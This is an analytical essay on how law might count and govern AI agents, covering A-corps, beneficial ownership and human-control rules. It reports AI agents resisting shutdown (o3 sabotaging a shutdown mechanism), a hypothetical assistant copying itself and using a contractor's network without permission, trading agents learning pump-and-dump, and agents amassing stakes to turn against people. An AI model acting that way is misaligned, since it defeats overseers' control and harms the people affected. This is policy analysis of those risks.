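Even with perfect logs, it may be unclear whether one AI agent or several are behind a group of stakes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action by an AI system to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate agents, each with its own stable and coherent goals. They think Chan and colleagues' identifiers could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

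The main example is a household assistant that someone asks to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Months later, the owner learns that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs list a version of the assistant that nobody admits to running, and some of the other agents no longer exist. One could count the copies as a single agent because they began as the same model, or as many because each had its own task and memory.

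AI agents are hard to count. Agents built on different models can work as a team, and a single agent can change its model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original remains. A copy of an agent may include only its model or also everything the agent has learned. People can't reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from behaviour, but two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

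Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents should be counted according to their goals, since otherwise penalties will miss their target. They compare agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to continue. Similarly, freezing one shell company's shares would achieve little if a copy of its agent could pursue the same plan through another company.

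Some evidence suggests that copies matter to how models behave. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the group added to the instructions that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat their copies' survival as partly their own. The added instructions might instead have prompted the models to imitate stories about machines that fight for survival. The experiment was also about shutdown, and copies that act alike when facing shutdown might still compete for money.

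Counting AI agents by their goals could make ownership rules stricter or more lenient than present law. Twenty copies that work for unrelated clients may count as 20 agents if each pursues its own client's interests. If they pursue a common aim, they would count as one agent, even if their owners never made the kind of agreement that matters under disclosure law. But a regulator can't observe an aim directly, so it would still need messages, money flows or other evidence of coordination.

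### Companies for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to solve both identity problems. Identified humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Delaware's proposed AI-run companies are similar, but other companies could own them.

An A-corp would act through digital keys, in much the same way as secure websites prove who they are:

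1. A public registry records the A-corp, its human owners and the public part of its key.
2. An AI agent that manages the A-corp receives the secret part, which gives it full authority.
3. The managing agent issues limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to buy up to $100,000 of a certain company's shares, and another to vote them but not sell them.
4. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks the permission against the registry before accepting an order.

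Each order would leave a record that could be traced through the permissions to the A-corp and its owners. If brokers were part of the system, all three detection findings would be easier to make. The A-corp's holdings would be on record, its agents' purchases would be linked to one another, and its legal form would establish that AI agents ran it.

The A-corp is also meant to remove the need to count agents. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp's agents would all draw on the same assets. The managing agent would therefore have good reason to give broad permissions only to agents that shared its goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues predict that the remaining A-corps would behave like single agents, so a court could fine one without knowing how many agents it contained. The prediction rests on economic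 theory, and no A-corp exists to test it.

Businesses would have to pay for registration and for checking permissions. Owners would lose some privacy because they would have to disclose their identities and publicly record any sale of the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues say that a business partner need not learn the owner's name in ordinary dealings, just as a shop need not know the details a bank holds on a cardholder. But this gives owners little privacy if anyone can search the registry. Limited liability is meant to make the arrangement attractive to owners.

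They don't expect voluntary use to be enough, because some agents would lie about their status, some businesses would prefer not to know, and people harmed by strangers' agents don't choose to deal with them. They would therefore eventually require agents that take significant actions to register, and require businesses to check them. Penalties could include making a business that failed to check share liability for the harm. Stockbrokers who earn a fee on every order might well need such a penalty, since refusing an order would lose them money.

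People who trade for themselves would not have to register, which creates a large loophole. An agent that logs in as its owner looks like a person trading, so the owner can avoid the system by not disclosing the agent.

An owner could also spread its holdings over many small entities, for example by creating a separate A-corp for each 4% stake. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration costs, the need to fund each A-corp and the inconvenience would discourage this, but those costs are tiny compared with a stake worth millions of dollars. An owner who registered honestly would still be easy to catch, because the registry would show the same name behind every A-corp. If each A-corp had a different nominee, an investigator would again have to look for shared money and matching behaviour.

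### Following the profits

Andres Knobel proposes counting anyone who profits from a company as a beneficial owner, partly to address companies that AI agents set up by themselves. According to Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), some countries already include benefits in their definitions. Colombia, for instance, counts benefits such as the right to receive dividends.

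Requiring registers to name the people who receive a company's profits would mainly help with linkage. If one man received the profits of five companies run by AI agents, his name would appear in all five entries even if he owned none of them. The authorities could also question him about how the companies worked, which could lead to attribution. The drawback is that registers would name more people, including some who receive money but have no influence, such as an owner's elderly parents. Setting a minimum payment for registration would leave out many of them, but an owner could then keep recipients off the register by dividing the profits among several people.

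The definition fails when nobody takes the profits. An agent told to increase a company's value might reinvest all the company's profits for years, and shares can gain value without paying dividends. A rule could count the person who would receive the assets if the company closed, but a company with no human owner might have no such person. Knobel warns in ACAMS Today that AI may make beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete" as humans disappear from company structures.

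### Requiring a human in charge

A registry could require someone to appear in person before it forms a company. This would stop an agent from registering a company under an invented name, because software can't attend an appointment. It would also end online registration and slow down honest founders, especially those who live abroad. An agent or its owner could still pay a stranger to attend. Like Britain's identity checks, the appointment wouldn't show who made the company's decisions afterwards, though it would give investigators a real person to interview.

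Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (November 2026) calls for natural-person control and registration. Applied to shareholdings, such a rule could require every shareholder that uses an AI agent to register the agent and name a human who controls it. The register would tie each stake to the agent behind it, and entries naming the same person could be linked. Investment firms would bear most of the cost, because their staff would have to review decisions now left to software. Competitors in other countries might not have to do the same.

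Such a rule could easily give people only nominal control. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports from armed conflicts in which officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving the output of AI targeting systems, mainly confirming one characteristic of the target. If people can approve killing this quickly, they are unlikely to study every share purchase. An inspector could check how long each review took and how often the reviewer said no.

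### Could property rights make AI safer?

Most of these proposals treat an AI system's control of property as a danger to limit or at least watch. Lynn LoPucki, who warned that companies run by algorithms would attract criminals, would ban such companies. Arbel and colleagues disagree, and two of them, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, have argued elsewhere that rights for AI systems could make humans safer.

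Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans responsible won't be enough, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, and that the law also needs a way to influence the agents. They cite research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks learned to "pump and dump", driving up a share's price before selling it, although nobody had asked them to. A fine on the owner might come too late or fail to change how the agent traded. An agent that needed its company's assets for its own goals would have a reason to avoid the fine.

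Lawful property could also make rebellion less attractive. An agent whose goals conflict with people's would want resources whether or not it could own them legally. If it could earn and spend money openly, it would have less to gain from stealing or hiding, and more to lose, because a court could seize its assets. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have reason to help defend it. An agent that copied itself to a secret server would have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

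This would help with detection by encouraging agents to hold assets openly. But it would do little to stop them from gaining influence through lawful purchases, and could help them gain it faster. An agent might obey every rule for years, gather large stakes and then use them against people's interests once no court could easily stop it. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could confiscate the assets of a misbehaving A-corp and that its rivals would resist it. Both replies are stronger for a small A-corp than for one with large stakes in many of its rivals.

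They also accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but say that AI will become a large part of the economy in any case. Voters could tax A-corps, limit their size or exclude them from critical industries. This assumes governments would stay independent of the companies they regulate. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt this, since firms that profit from AI can spend some of the profits lobbying for weaker rules.

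The A-corp also needs human owners, who make it traceable and keep people in charge because they can take out its money or close it. But an agent has little reason to protect assets that its owner could remove tomorrow. Arbel and colleagues admit this limitation and suggest that sensible owners might let their agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. The more an agent could count on that money, the stronger its reason to obey the law would be, but the harder it would be for the owner to take the money back.
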